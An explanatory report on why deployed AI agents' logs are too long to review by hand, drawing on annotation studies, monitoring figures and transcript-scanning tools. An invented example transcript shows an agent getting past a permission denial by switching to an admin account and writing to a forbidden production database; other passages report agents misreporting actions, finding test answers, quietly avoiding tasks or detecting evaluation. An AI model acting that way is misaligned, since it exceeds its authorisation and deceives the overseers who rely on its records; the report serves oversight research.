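# The volume of logs produced by deployed AI agents and the problem of reviewing them by hand

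## What an AI agent records and how long it takes to read

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and takes many actions towards a goal with little human input. Companies use agents to write and test software, search documents, answer customers and do research. The software around the agent records the text the model receives and writes, the tools it uses and the results they return. Anyone who later needs to know what the agent did, whether because of a broken system, a complaint, a safety test or a legal duty, has to start from this record.

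Engineers rarely read the logs of conventional software line by line. They count, filter and search them with programs. This works less well for AI agents, because their logs are very long and consist largely of prose, code and documents, which are harder to sort by program. One run can produce more words than most novels, and at least one company runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from the first instruction until the agent stops. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several partner organisations, uses "log" for any record generated by the use of an AI system. It lists four kinds of content: what goes into the model, what the model writes, its exchanges with the environment around it, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. The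 transcript is the part of the log that records one run in order. Engineers usually measure its length in tokens, the units in which models read and write text. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word.

### What each step of the loop adds

The loop begins with the scaffold, the program that surrounds the model. The scaffold sends the model standing instructions from the company that runs the agent, a description of each tool, and the task. This text opens the transcript and is often the only place where the limits of the job appear, such as a rule against contacting customers.

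At each step, many current models first write a chain of thought, which is their reasoning before they answer or act. The model then writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs, for example to open a file, run a command or search for a phrase. The scaffold carries out the request, often inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that limits the damage from mistakes. It adds the result, such as a file, a web page or an error message, to the transcript as tool output. It also saves metadata with each entry, such as the time, the model's name and the number of tokens. The scaffold then sends the model the whole history with the new output at the end, and the next step begins. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer instead of another tool call, or when the run reaches a limit on time, steps or tokens.

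Suppose that a shop gives an agent this task: "Last night's sales report is empty. Find out why and fix it. Do not change anything in the production database." (The production database is the live one on which the business runs.) An invented transcript of the next four steps might look like this:

| Step | Chain of thought | Tool call | Tool output | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The report script may have failed. I will read its log. | Show the last 200 lines of report.log | 200 lines, ending in "0 rows found in sales_daily" | 09:14:02; 3,140 tokens; OK |
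| 2 | The script ran but found nothing. Did last night's sales arrive at all? | Count yesterday's rows in sales_raw | Permission denied for user report_reader | 09:14:09; 160 tokens; ERROR |
| 3 | This account cannot read that table. The settings file lists another one that can. | Repeat the count as user admin | 18,422 rows | 09:14:20; 190 tokens; OK |
| 4 | The sales arrived, but the nightly copy did not run. I will run it now. | Copy yesterday's rows to sales_daily | 18,422 rows written | 09:15:47; 240 tokens; OK |

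The agent then reports, truthfully, that last night's sales now appear. It has also written to the production database, which the task did not allow, using an account nobody had given it for this job.

Real logs are often less complete than this table. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and timing, but fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions it acted under. By their account, a logging tool can capture a command and its result directly, but the model or its developer has to expose the reasoning, and someone has to link each action to the permission that covered it. Without the chain of thought in step 3, a reader of the invented transcript would see only that the agent changed accounts. Some research systems try to fill such gaps by reconstructing plausible reasoning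 from the inputs and outputs, but Wang and colleagues point out that this text is inferred, and so is further removed from the evidence than anything the agent wrote.

What gets logged also depends on where the recording software sits. Most of the logging systems in the survey run inside the agent's own framework, where they can link each action to the step that caused it, but they can record only what the framework exposes. A smaller group intercepts traffic between the agent and the network or operating system. These systems catch actions that the framework misses, but an analyst then has to work out which agent acted and why. Only a few systems combine the two approaches.

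### The difference from a conventional software log

A programmer who writes ordinary software decides in advance what its log lines will look like, so the log contains a finite set of line types. A payment service might print "timeout after 3000 ms, order 48213" thousands of times a month, with only the two numbers changing. Because lines of the same type mean the same thing, an engineer can strip out the numbers, group the lines by template, count each group per minute and set an alarm for any count that climbs too high, without having to read most of the lines.

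Only part of an agent's log has a fixed format. Monitoring software often stores a run as a trace, a nested set of timed records of each model call and tool call, in which a sub-task appears inside the task that started it. The logging framework fixes this hierarchy and the metadata, such as each record's type and the model's identity. The records also contain the user's questions, the documents the agent retrieved and the messages the model wrote, which follow no template written in advance. Wang and colleagues call agent logs "semi-structured" for this reason.

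A filter on the wrapper can find every run that lasted more than an hour, or every call to a particular tool. Applied to the invented transcript, a filter for errors returns only step 2, the one step where the shop's access controls worked. Steps 3 and 4 have the status OK, and only someone who knows the task and which account the agent was supposed to use can see what is wrong with them. That takes a glance in a four-step transcript, but in one of several hundred steps, a long novel's worth of text may separate the instruction from the action that violates it.

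Searching for words has a similar weakness, because a model can express one idea in many ways. Dubois and colleagues searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find agents that had refused to carry out parts of a security test. They then read by hand and found refusals that contained none of the obvious phrases.

Even dull output can matter. Dubois and colleagues cite AgentHarm, a set of tests that measure whether agents comply with harmful requests. Researchers noticed only later that its error messages had exposed the full file path of the evaluation, including a folder with a name like "benchmark". A model that read the path could infer that it was being tested and might behave differently. Any ordinary error filter would have counted these messages as routine failures, and a person skimming the transcript would probably have missed them too.

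Agent logs would be easier to store and compare if all agents used one format, and several projects in the survey by Wang and colleagues convert logs from different frameworks into a common one. Even after conversion, fields with the same name can hold different things. One framework may use "result" for a tool's raw reply and another for the model's summary of that reply, so a count across both would mix replies with summaries.

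### Where the volume comes from

Agents now work for longer before they stop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in the longest sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the time the agent worked without a pause rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The length of task that models can complete has grown even more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites an estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. That figure is the time a skilled person would need, so the model may finish sooner, but a task of that size still involves many steps.

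Much of the text in a transcript comes from tools. In step 1 of the invented example, the agent wrote two short sentences and a command, and the tool returned 200 lines. Tools tend to return everything they have. A web page includes its menus and footers, and a test program may list every test that passed before the one that failed. Each time the agent changes a line of code and reruns the tests, the list goes into the transcript again. Ten failed attempts can leave ten nearly identical lists, and the reader may need only the one line that differs between them.

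Agents also start other agents. A coding agent may have one sub-agent search for a bug and another write tests. Each sub-agent produces its own transcript, and the parent's transcript may contain only a summary of the results. To follow the work, a reader has to read the separate transcripts and also know which agent passed what to which. Wang and colleagues found that logging systems record these exchanges less consistently than they record activity inside a single agent. A reviewer may therefore have detailed records of each agent without a reliable account of how their work fitted together.

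People run many agents side by side. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reported that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff used the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. A growing share of researchers had four or more agent sessions open at once, including sub-agents. Evaluators also repeat runs, because an agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. In the worked example by Dubois and colleagues, agents attempted 40 security challenges ten times each, for a total of 400 runs.

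The effects of these causes multiply. If tasks take twice as many steps, each task involves two agents instead of one, and staff start three times as many tasks, the text grows twelvefold.

One agent transcript can be up to hundreds of thousands of tokens long, according to Transluce, a research organisation that built a tool for analysing such transcripts. Each of the 400 runs in the example by Dubois and colleagues could use up to 2.5 million tokens, but a run may stop far below that limit. The transcript can also be much shorter than the run's token count, for reasons given in the next part.

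The most detailed public figures on the size of an agent fleet come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. If both numbers describe the same agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds on average, day and night.

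People at Anthropic read very little of this directly. An automated system checks every action before it happens. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a second system analyses the activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) puts the flagged share at one to two transcripts in every 1,000. Together, these figures imply a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.

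That total is hard to reconcile with the count of decisions. A billion decisions a month is about 226 million a week, or only two to five per transcript, which is far too few for agents that work for hours. The second system may split long runs into pieces and count each piece, or it may cover agents that the count of decisions leaves out. The number of transcripts is therefore a poor guide to the amount of text unless the organisation also states what it counts as one transcript.

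### Recorded text and processed tokens

Many organisations know precisely how many tokens their agents use, because they pay by the token. This number is usually far larger than the amount of text that someone would have to read. A language model has no memory between calls, so the scaffold has to send it the history again at every step, and the same text is counted many times.

Take a run of 100 steps in which each step adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript. The finished transcript holds 100 × 2,000 = 200,000 tokens. At the first step the model processes 2,000 tokens, at the second 4,000, at the third 6,000, and at the hundredth 200,000. The sum is

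2,000 × (1 + 2 + 3 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10,100,000 tokens.

The model has processed about 10.1 million tokens, while the transcript contains 200,000. In general, for *n* steps of *s* tokens each, the transcript contains *ns* tokens and the model processes *sn*(*n* + 1)/2. The model therefore processes (*n* + 1)/2 times as many tokens as a reader of the transcript would, or 50.5 times as many for the 100 steps here. Doubling the number of steps doubles the length of the transcript and roughly quadruples the number of tokens the model processes.

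In practice, many scaffolds replace old parts of the history with a summary once it grows too long. This reduces processing but adds the summary to the transcript. Many providers also store the unchanged part of the history and charge less for reusing it, so the bill grows more slowly than the token count. In either case, the number of tokens processed still differs from the length of the transcript, by an amount that depends on how the scaffold works.

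Growth in spending is also an unreliable measure of growth in text. At the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, its median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent computation a day in mid-August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal. In October the figure was $2,400, and the top tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 worth a day, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median thus grew about fourfold in two months. If researchers started four times as many runs of the same kind, the text also grew fourfold. If they ran the same number of agents for longer, the text would only have doubled, by the formula above. A switch to a more expensive model could raise spending without adding any text. To find out how much it would have to review, an organisation needs to count each token in its stored transcripts once.

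### How long the reading takes

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. The average for fiction was 260, because fiction uses shorter words. At 238 words a minute and 0.75 words per token, a person reads about 19,000 tokens an hour.

A transcript of 300,000 tokens, which is within the range that Transluce describes, contains about 225,000 words. At 238 words per minute, reading it takes about 15.8 hours, or two working days without a break. The transcript is nearly twelve times as long as Brysbaert's own manuscript, which has more than 19,000 words and which the British Psychological Society warned its readers would take about 80 minutes to read.

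An organisation that produces 1,000 transcripts of this length a day would need 15,800 hours to read each day's output, or about 1,970 eight-hour shifts. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, according to Education Progress's summary of the same research. A team reading at 300 words a minute would still need about 1,560 shifts, and one reading at 175 would need about 2,680. Random sampling makes the job feasible, but reading one transcript in a hundred would still occupy 20 people full time.

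The estimate leaves several things out, and they do not all pull in the same direction.

Reviewers would skim 200 lines of routine output, but how much this helps depends on whether they know what to look for. Brysbaert found no evidence that people have different "gears" of reading, apart from reading a text and scanning it. Scanning is good for finding a known word or command, but it works badly on the invented transcript, because a reviewer would notice "permission denied" and miss "18,422 rows written".

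Repeated text also makes a transcript quicker to review than its length suggests. If an agent opens the same 4,000-token file five times, the transcript contains 20,000 tokens of that file, but a reviewer needs to read the file only once if she can tell that it did not change.

Reading time is harder to estimate for code than for prose. The ratio of 0.75 words to a token holds for ordinary English but not for program code, file paths and tables of numbers, and the figure of 238 words a minute comes from studies of people reading prose. A reviewer can skip a long string of random characters instantly, although it may contain dozens of tokens. Dense code that she has to follow line by line may take far longer to read than its word count suggests.

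The most serious problem with the estimate is probably that it counts the time needed to read a transcript but not the time needed to understand it. To judge step 4 of the invented example, a reviewer has to know that the table sales_daily belongs to the production database and whether the agent was allowed to use the admin account. Neither fact is in the transcript, so she may have to open the settings file, ask a colleague or consult the transcript of a sub-agent.

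The estimate of 15.8 hours to read one transcript may be several times too high or much too low. The exact figure hardly matters at 1,000 transcripts a day, because even if skimming and repetition cut the work by nine tenths, reading them would still take 197 shifts a day.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for Anthropic in August 2026. Suppose each of the billion decisions left only 50 tokens of text, about the length of a short command and a one-line reply. The month's record would come to 50 billion tokens, and reading it once would take about 328,000 eight-hour shifts. Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees, according to Inc. Russia (2026), so each of them would have to read for about 94 working days to get through that one month's record. The 50-token figure is an assumption, but any realistic value would be higher.

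Inc. Russia, citing Anthropic's study of its own staff, reports that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce. At Brysbaert's reading rate, a person can read about 76,000 tokens in four hours, a quarter of one long transcript, so the estimate may well refer to the messages and documents that agents deliver, not their full logs. Reviewing logs would also compete with other demands on the same people. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of the delays in Anthropic's Claude sessions occur because an agent is waiting for a person to respond.

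## Reading agent transcripts by hand: research studies that tried it

Several research teams have had people read agent transcripts by hand, usually to catalogue the ways agents fail. In two projects from 2025, people with technical knowledge read about 150 runs each and labelled what had gone wrong.

### Drawing up a list of failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied systems in which several agents share a task. For example, one agent might plan a program, another write it and a third test it. They counted a run as a failure if the system did not achieve what the task required. This is easy to establish from the result, which does not show where the work went wrong. The team analysed 150 traces with the help of expert annotators and identified 14 kinds of failure, which they sorted into three groups: faults in the design of the system,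 breakdowns between agents, and poor checking of the finished work.

Such a list is useful only if different people apply it in the same way, so three annotators labelled 15 traces independently. They discussed the cases where their labels differed and revised the definitions. The team reports an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.88.

The team then had a language model apply the finished list so that labelling could continue without human readers. The published dataset contains more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven systems, compared with the 150 traces used to develop the list.

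### What the agreement score measures

Two readers who label transcripts at random will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the readers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Suppose that two readers go through 100 transcripts and note for each whether the agent ignored an instruction. Both answer yes for 20 transcripts and no for 60. On the other 20 they disagree, with each reader giving ten of the yes answers. They agree on 80 transcripts, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. Each reader answered yes 30 times, however, and two people who gave random answers at that rate would both say yes in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of cases and both say no in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.58, and

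κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two readers in the example got about halfway from chance to perfect agreement, and Cemri and colleagues' annotators got almost nine tenths of the way.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. In *AgentLTL* (2026), an automatic check and a language model each judged whether the answers in 1,917 traces were supported by what the agent's tools had returned. They agreed on 77.6 per cent of the traces, but kappa, which makes this correction, was only 0.09. The check accepted 20.9 per cent of the answers and the model 6.4 per cent. Because both rejected most answers, random labels at the same rates would have agreed about 75 per cent of the time.

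Two readers can reach a high kappa without having seen the same thing in a transcript. Both may write "ignored an instruction" with different moments in mind, and a problem they both overlook counts as agreement.

Agreement also depends heavily on the question. In *SecondChance* (2026), a study of how agents recover from mistakes, two of the authors answered six questions about each of ten conversations and agreed on all 60 answers. The questions were narrow, such as whether the user had explicitly agreed to a correction after the agent described it. They also had the agent's rules and knew which error to examine. A reviewer who opens an unfamiliar transcript to see whether anything is wrong has much less information.

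### Marking every error in a trace

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of 148 agent traces with errors marked by hand. Most of the traces come from GAIA, a set of questions that an agent has to research, here by searching the web. The rest come from SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes bugs in real software projects. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging went through the steps in order. For each error, they recorded the exact step where it occurred, its type, the evidence for it and its likely impact.

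The GAIA traces averaged about 287,000 tokens and the SWE-bench traces about 617,000, as counted by one model's tokenizer, and the longest trace was 7.5 million. Annotators spent an average of 30 minutes on each GAIA trace and 40 on each SWE-bench trace. At the reading speed used earlier, 287,000 tokens would take about 15 hours, so the annotators cannot have read these files word for word. They probably did not need to, because raw trace files contain a lot of formatting and metadata and often repeat the same history with each model call.

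Machine learning researchers checked the labels in four rounds, which took longer than the annotation itself and brought the total to about 110 minutes for a GAIA trace and 120 for a SWE-bench trace. The whole dataset therefore took roughly 275 hours, or seven working weeks for one person. At the same pace, reviewing the 100,000 or so transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring system flags each week would take about 4,600 people working full time. The annotators did not check the agents' claims against the web or other outside sources, which Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge would have taken more time.

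TRAIL does not report a kappa score. To measure agreement, reviewers checked the labels on another 63 traces and changed them on about 62 of 1,141 steps, or between 5 and 6 per cent. Deshpande and colleagues take this as a sign of high agreement, but it is a weaker test than independent labelling, since a reviewer who starts from someone else's labels may simply accept them. Most steps also contain no error, which leaves little to disagree about. If errors were as common in these traces as in the main dataset, only about 330 of the steps contained one, and 62 changes are more significant relative to that number. Many of the changes concerned matters of judgement, such as whether an agent had wasted resources by repeating a tool call or had made a claim without evidence.

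The annotators found 841 errors, or between five and six per trace on average. About 42 per cent were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions. In one run, an agent that meant to list the first 20 entries in a folder printed the first 20 characters of the text instead. The team had encouraged some of these mistakes by giving the software agent extra rules, such as limits on the length of its output, so the proportions are a poor guide to agents in ordinary use. Many of the errors were minor. Failures of outside services and other system faults were rare, but Deshpande and colleagues warn that agents often have more trouble recovering from them.

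### How well models find the same errors

Deshpande and colleagues then gave whole traces to eight language models and asked them to find the errors. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the step and the type of error 18 per cent of the time on GAIA and 5 per cent on SWE-bench. Some SWE-bench traces were too long for three of the models to process.

These scores are out of date, but newer ones are hard to compare with them. The leaderboard for Patronus AI's *TRAIL* had no entry later than May 2025 when last copied in August 2026, and the later results come mainly from companies promoting their own tools. In *AgentCompass*, Kartik, Sapra and colleagues (2025) tested a system from their company, FutureAGI, that analyses a trace in several stages. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models on whole traces.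 They then tested a system from their company, Deepchecks, in which GPT-5.4 assesses each step separately and looks for patterns across the run.

| Reader | Year | GAIA: right step | GAIA: right step and type | SWE-bench: right step | SWE-bench: right step and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace | 2025 | 55% | 18% | 24% | 5% |
| AgentCompass | 2025 | 66% | 24% | 25% | 5% |
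| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole trace | 2026 | 34% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole trace | 2026 | 26% | 9% | 7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 2026 | 29% | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 in the Deepchecks system | 2026 | 82% | 62% | 86% | 64% |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison, because the same model did far better when it did not have to process the whole trace at once. The apparent decline from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro is more likely due to differences between the two teams' set-ups than to a loss of ability. All of these models now have successors.

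Madvil and colleagues define these percentages as the share of errors reported by the model that match a human label. The percentages don't measure recall, the share of human-labelled errors that the model found, so a system that reported only the most obvious errors could score well and still miss most errors.

Newer datasets suggest that the problem is still unsolved. *CodeTracer* (2026) introduced a much larger collection of more than 3,000 coding runs with the faulty steps marked. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested whether models could find the one critical error in a failed run. Given the full run, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right step in about 31 per cent of cases overall, ranging from 17 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, to 52.5 per cent on τ²-bench, in which agents deal with simulated customers.

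### Why reading everything would still miss problems

All of these scores use the human labels as ground truth, but the labels are probably incomplete. Kartik and colleagues report that AgentCompass found real errors that TRAIL's annotators had missed, including some related to safety. However, they were assessing their own product, which also checks for types of error that aren't on TRAIL's list. The annotators may have missed some of these problems because they weren't asked to look for them.

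TRAIL's annotators had an easier job in one respect than reviewers at a company that runs agents, because they found errors in 144 of the 148 traces. Anthropic's monitoring system flags only a tiny share of transcripts, which suggests that serious problems are likely to be much rarer in ordinary use.

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rarely there, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that they missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

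Professionals miss rare targets too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners. Wolfe and others later tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that improved the detection of rare targets was to insert short bursts of images in which targets were common and tell people whether they had answered correctly, but this also led to more false alarms. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention.

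These experiments used pictures, letters, road scenes and medical scans rather than pages of prose, so they apply only partly to transcripts. The participants knew what kind of thing they were looking for, and it was visible somewhere in front of them. The violation in the invented sales-report transcript does not stand out on the page, which probably makes a transcript harder to search than a picture. But a reviewer who reads a transcript in order, without skimming, will at least reach the relevant passage, while someone searching a picture may give up before looking at the right spot.

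Breast screening is perhaps the closest parallel. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in North America at three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened. It also notes that a scan stays in view until the radiologist moves on, unlike the brief signals in older attention experiments. The same is true of a transcript. Reviewers who see mostly harmless transcripts will therefore probably miss a larger share of problems than TRAIL's annotators did, but the experiments don't show how much larger.

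### What people notice when they check an agent's work

Studies of people who check real agents suggest that a plausible record can also falsely reassure a reader. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with twelve participants each. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and shows the user a running description of its steps, with summaries and screenshots.

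In the first study, employees of a large technology company gave the agent three tasks and could correct it as it worked. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems, the person and the agent together failed on one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from an annual aquarium pass. In the failed pizza order, the agent logged that it had put three items in the basket, and the participant read this and believed it, but the basket contained only two. Reading more of the log would not have helped, because the log was wrong.

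The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used this result to design a new interface, which shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with this interface, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach had been reasonable.

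Two other studies had more encouraging results. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about agents' runs, such as how the agent spent its time and which files it produced. They answered 93 per cent correctly with a new interface and 80 per cent with an existing one. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), a visual display of coding runs raised accuracy from 76 to 95 per cent and cut the average time per question from about 100 seconds to 44.

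These results may differ from those of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues because the tasks were different. A participant who has to answer a set question knows what to look for, while someone deciding whether to trust an agent's answer first has to work out what might be wrong with it. Better displays clearly help people answer set questions, but there is less evidence that they help people decide whether to trust an answer. The studies with eight or twelve participants are also too small to settle this.

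People at work may not read as carefully as participants in a study. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes interviews in which seventeen developers said they mostly spot-check agents and rely on rules of thumb. The paper also describes a study in which four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's output. If other reviewers do the same, a company could record a transcript as reviewed by a person who had read only parts of it.

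### Failures nobody had thought to search for

A person reading transcripts by hand can still notice problems that nobody thought to build a filter for. Cemri and colleagues had to read the traces to identify their 14 kinds of failure before they could count them. Once they had written the definitions, a language model could look for the same failures in many more runs.

In one case from TRAIL, an agent wrote that it would now call its search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the task. Printing text is a valid command, so a filter for error messages could easily miss this step, and a search for the search agent's name would find the sentence announcing the call. An engineer could write a program to detect announced calls that never happened, but would be unlikely to think of it before someone had read a transcript like this one.

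## Searching transcripts with programs and language models: the evaluators' method

Several organisations that test AI systems now combine reading by hand with automated searches, and the guide by Dubois and colleagues turns their experience into a seven-step procedure. One contributor was the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that the centre had built its own search tools to find agents that cheated in its tests.

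The guide calls any automated search for a pattern in logs a scanner. When the scanner is a language model, many researchers call it a judge. The worked example began with unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. The models might have lacked the skill, or something else might have stopped them.

| Step | What the analyst does | In the worked example |
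|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Chooses a broad question | Are the test results valid? |
| 2. Prepare a database | Collects the logs, removes incomplete runs and puts the fields in one format | 1,247 transcripts from four models |
| 3. Explore the logs | Reads some transcripts and tries simple searches | Some agents had declined steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway |
| 4. Refine the question | Names signs that would be visible in a transcript | Did the agent refuse, openly or by avoiding the task? |
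| 5. Develop a scanner | Writes definitions and tries them on a few transcripts | A language model sorts each run into one of four categories |
| 6. Validate the scanner | Compares its results with human labels | A researcher labels a sample of the runs |
| 7. Use the results | Acts on single cases or analyses them all statistically | Refusals counted for each model |

The team's search for three telltale words found only some of the refusals. The language-model scanner instead used definitions to decide whether the agent had made an earnest attempt, refused in part but made real progress, avoided the task without saying so, or refused throughout. It read each transcript to the end, because an agent that refuses at first may comply later. The team tried it on ten transcripts and then on ten more. In some of these, the scanner continued the security challenge itself instead of grading the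 run, so the team rewrote its instructions.

Simple programs remain useful where the wording is fixed. Searching the tool outputs for "command not found", for example, will list every missing program without help from a language model. For everything else, Dubois and colleagues recommend that analysts define each category with examples of what does and does not belong in it, and add an "other" category for unexpected cases. The scanner should also quote the lines that support its answer, because scanners sometimes report things that the transcript does not contain. Splitting long transcripts into pieces works better, which fits the earlier finding that GPT-5.4 located far more errors when it assessed each step separately. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of this advice comes from informal experience and that nobody has tested it systematically.

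### Which transcripts people should read

People have to read some transcripts in step 3, before anyone knows what the scanner should look for. Dubois and colleagues advise reading some of them in full and only the beginning and end of others. The sample should include short, medium and long runs, because agents may behave differently in each.

The guide also suggests looking where problems are likely. An agent that succeeded in suspiciously few steps may have found a shortcut. One that nearly reached its step or token limit may have been struggling with a broken tool or a badly designed task. Reviewers can also follow up on error messages, tasks on which an agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and cases where a model solves hard tasks but fails easy ones. Rare but important categories need a larger share of the sample than they have in the data. If one conversation in 20 concerns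 a mental health crisis, a random sample of 40 would contain only about two.

A sample chosen in this way is good for finding problems but gives a distorted picture of how common they are. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 transcripts contain a serious error message. A reviewer reads 100 of these and 100 of the other 9,500, and finds unauthorised actions in 20 of the first group and one of the second. That makes 21 out of 200, or 10.5 per cent. To estimate the rate in the whole collection, she has to scale each group up to its real size:

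0.20 × 500 + 0.01 × 9,500 = 100 + 95 = 195 transcripts, or about 2 per cent.

Almost half of this estimate comes from a single transcript in the second group, so the true figure could be quite different. The reviewer would have to read more of the ordinary-looking transcripts to get a more precise estimate.

### Checking the scanner against human labels

Besides recall, analysts measure a scanner's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. They often combine the two in the F1 score,

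F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if both are high. In the worked example, the scanner reached an F1 score of 0.998 when it simply had to say whether an agent had refused, and chose the right one of the four categories 99 per cent of the time.

The example explains the procedure well, but its figures are weak evidence of how accurate such scanners are. A single researcher supplied the labels. When the team noticed in the results that some agents had given up and declared a challenge unsolvable, it widened the definition of avoidance to include them, then tested the scanner against the same validation set again. The guide also describes the data inconsistently, with 400 runs of 40 challenges in one place and 1,247 transcripts of 15 challenges in another, and it names two different models as the scanner.

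A common mistake is to check only the runs that the scanner has flagged. Like the TRAIL percentages, this measures precision but not recall. Dubois and colleagues therefore tell analysts to read a sample of unflagged runs too. If the behaviour is very rare, even a large sample may contain no examples, so they suggest starting with a broader scanner. To find agents that looked up test answers, for instance, an analyst can first flag every run that used the internet and then have people review those runs.

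### What scanners found in a large collection of runs

Evaluators do much of the technical work with two tools, Inspect Scout and Transluce's Docent. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Meridian Labs, a software developer, built Inspect Scout, which runs scanners on thousands of transcripts in parallel. According to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, it comes with ready-made scanners for refusals, calls to unavailable tools, and signs that a model has detected that it is being tested. In Docent's usual method, described in Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a language model answers the same question about each transcript separately, and a second step groups the answers, for example by cause. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, users receive a report that cites the runs behind each claim, so they can check it.

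Problems found this way are sometimes easy to fix. Transluce used Docent on a security test called InterCode and found that agents were calling software packages that weren't installed. Installing them raised the share of tasks GPT-4o solved from 68.6 to 78 per cent.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used Docent on a larger scale in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 and used 2.5 billion tokens. They ran Docent on 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks, about a tenth of the total.

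In eight cases on AssistantBench, a web research benchmark, the agent came across the correct answer online, either in a copy of the benchmark's dataset or in a research paper. One of these agents found the answer in a summary of a paper, decided not to use it and went on with the task. A scanner that only checked whether the answer appeared in the agent's search results would have wrongly flagged this run as cheating.

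The evaluators also found costly mistakes in a simulated airline booking service. One agent refunded $200 for a delayed flight when the rules allowed $100. Another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. An ordinary leaderboard would score both agents the same as one that simply failed to help.

Through Docent, the team also found a mistake in the test itself. One airline agent received example conversations as guidance, and these included tasks from the test, so the agent had seen some of the answers. The file of examples came from the benchmark's official software, and the team had spent $1,000 on these runs before it found the leak and discarded the results.

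People checked the scanner by reviewing 31 to 49 flagged runs for each of three questions, and found that 87, 94 and 100 per cent of the flags were correct. The eight discovered answers are a minimum, because Kapoor and colleagues did not measure recall. Confirming that a long transcript contains nothing to flag is much harder than checking a flag.

Scanner results can also show which behaviours are correlated with success. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, agents that wrote their own test and passed it solved at least part of the task 50 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the others. Writing tests may not explain the whole difference, because agents may find it easier to write tests for easy tasks.

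### Faults in half the tasks of an airline benchmark

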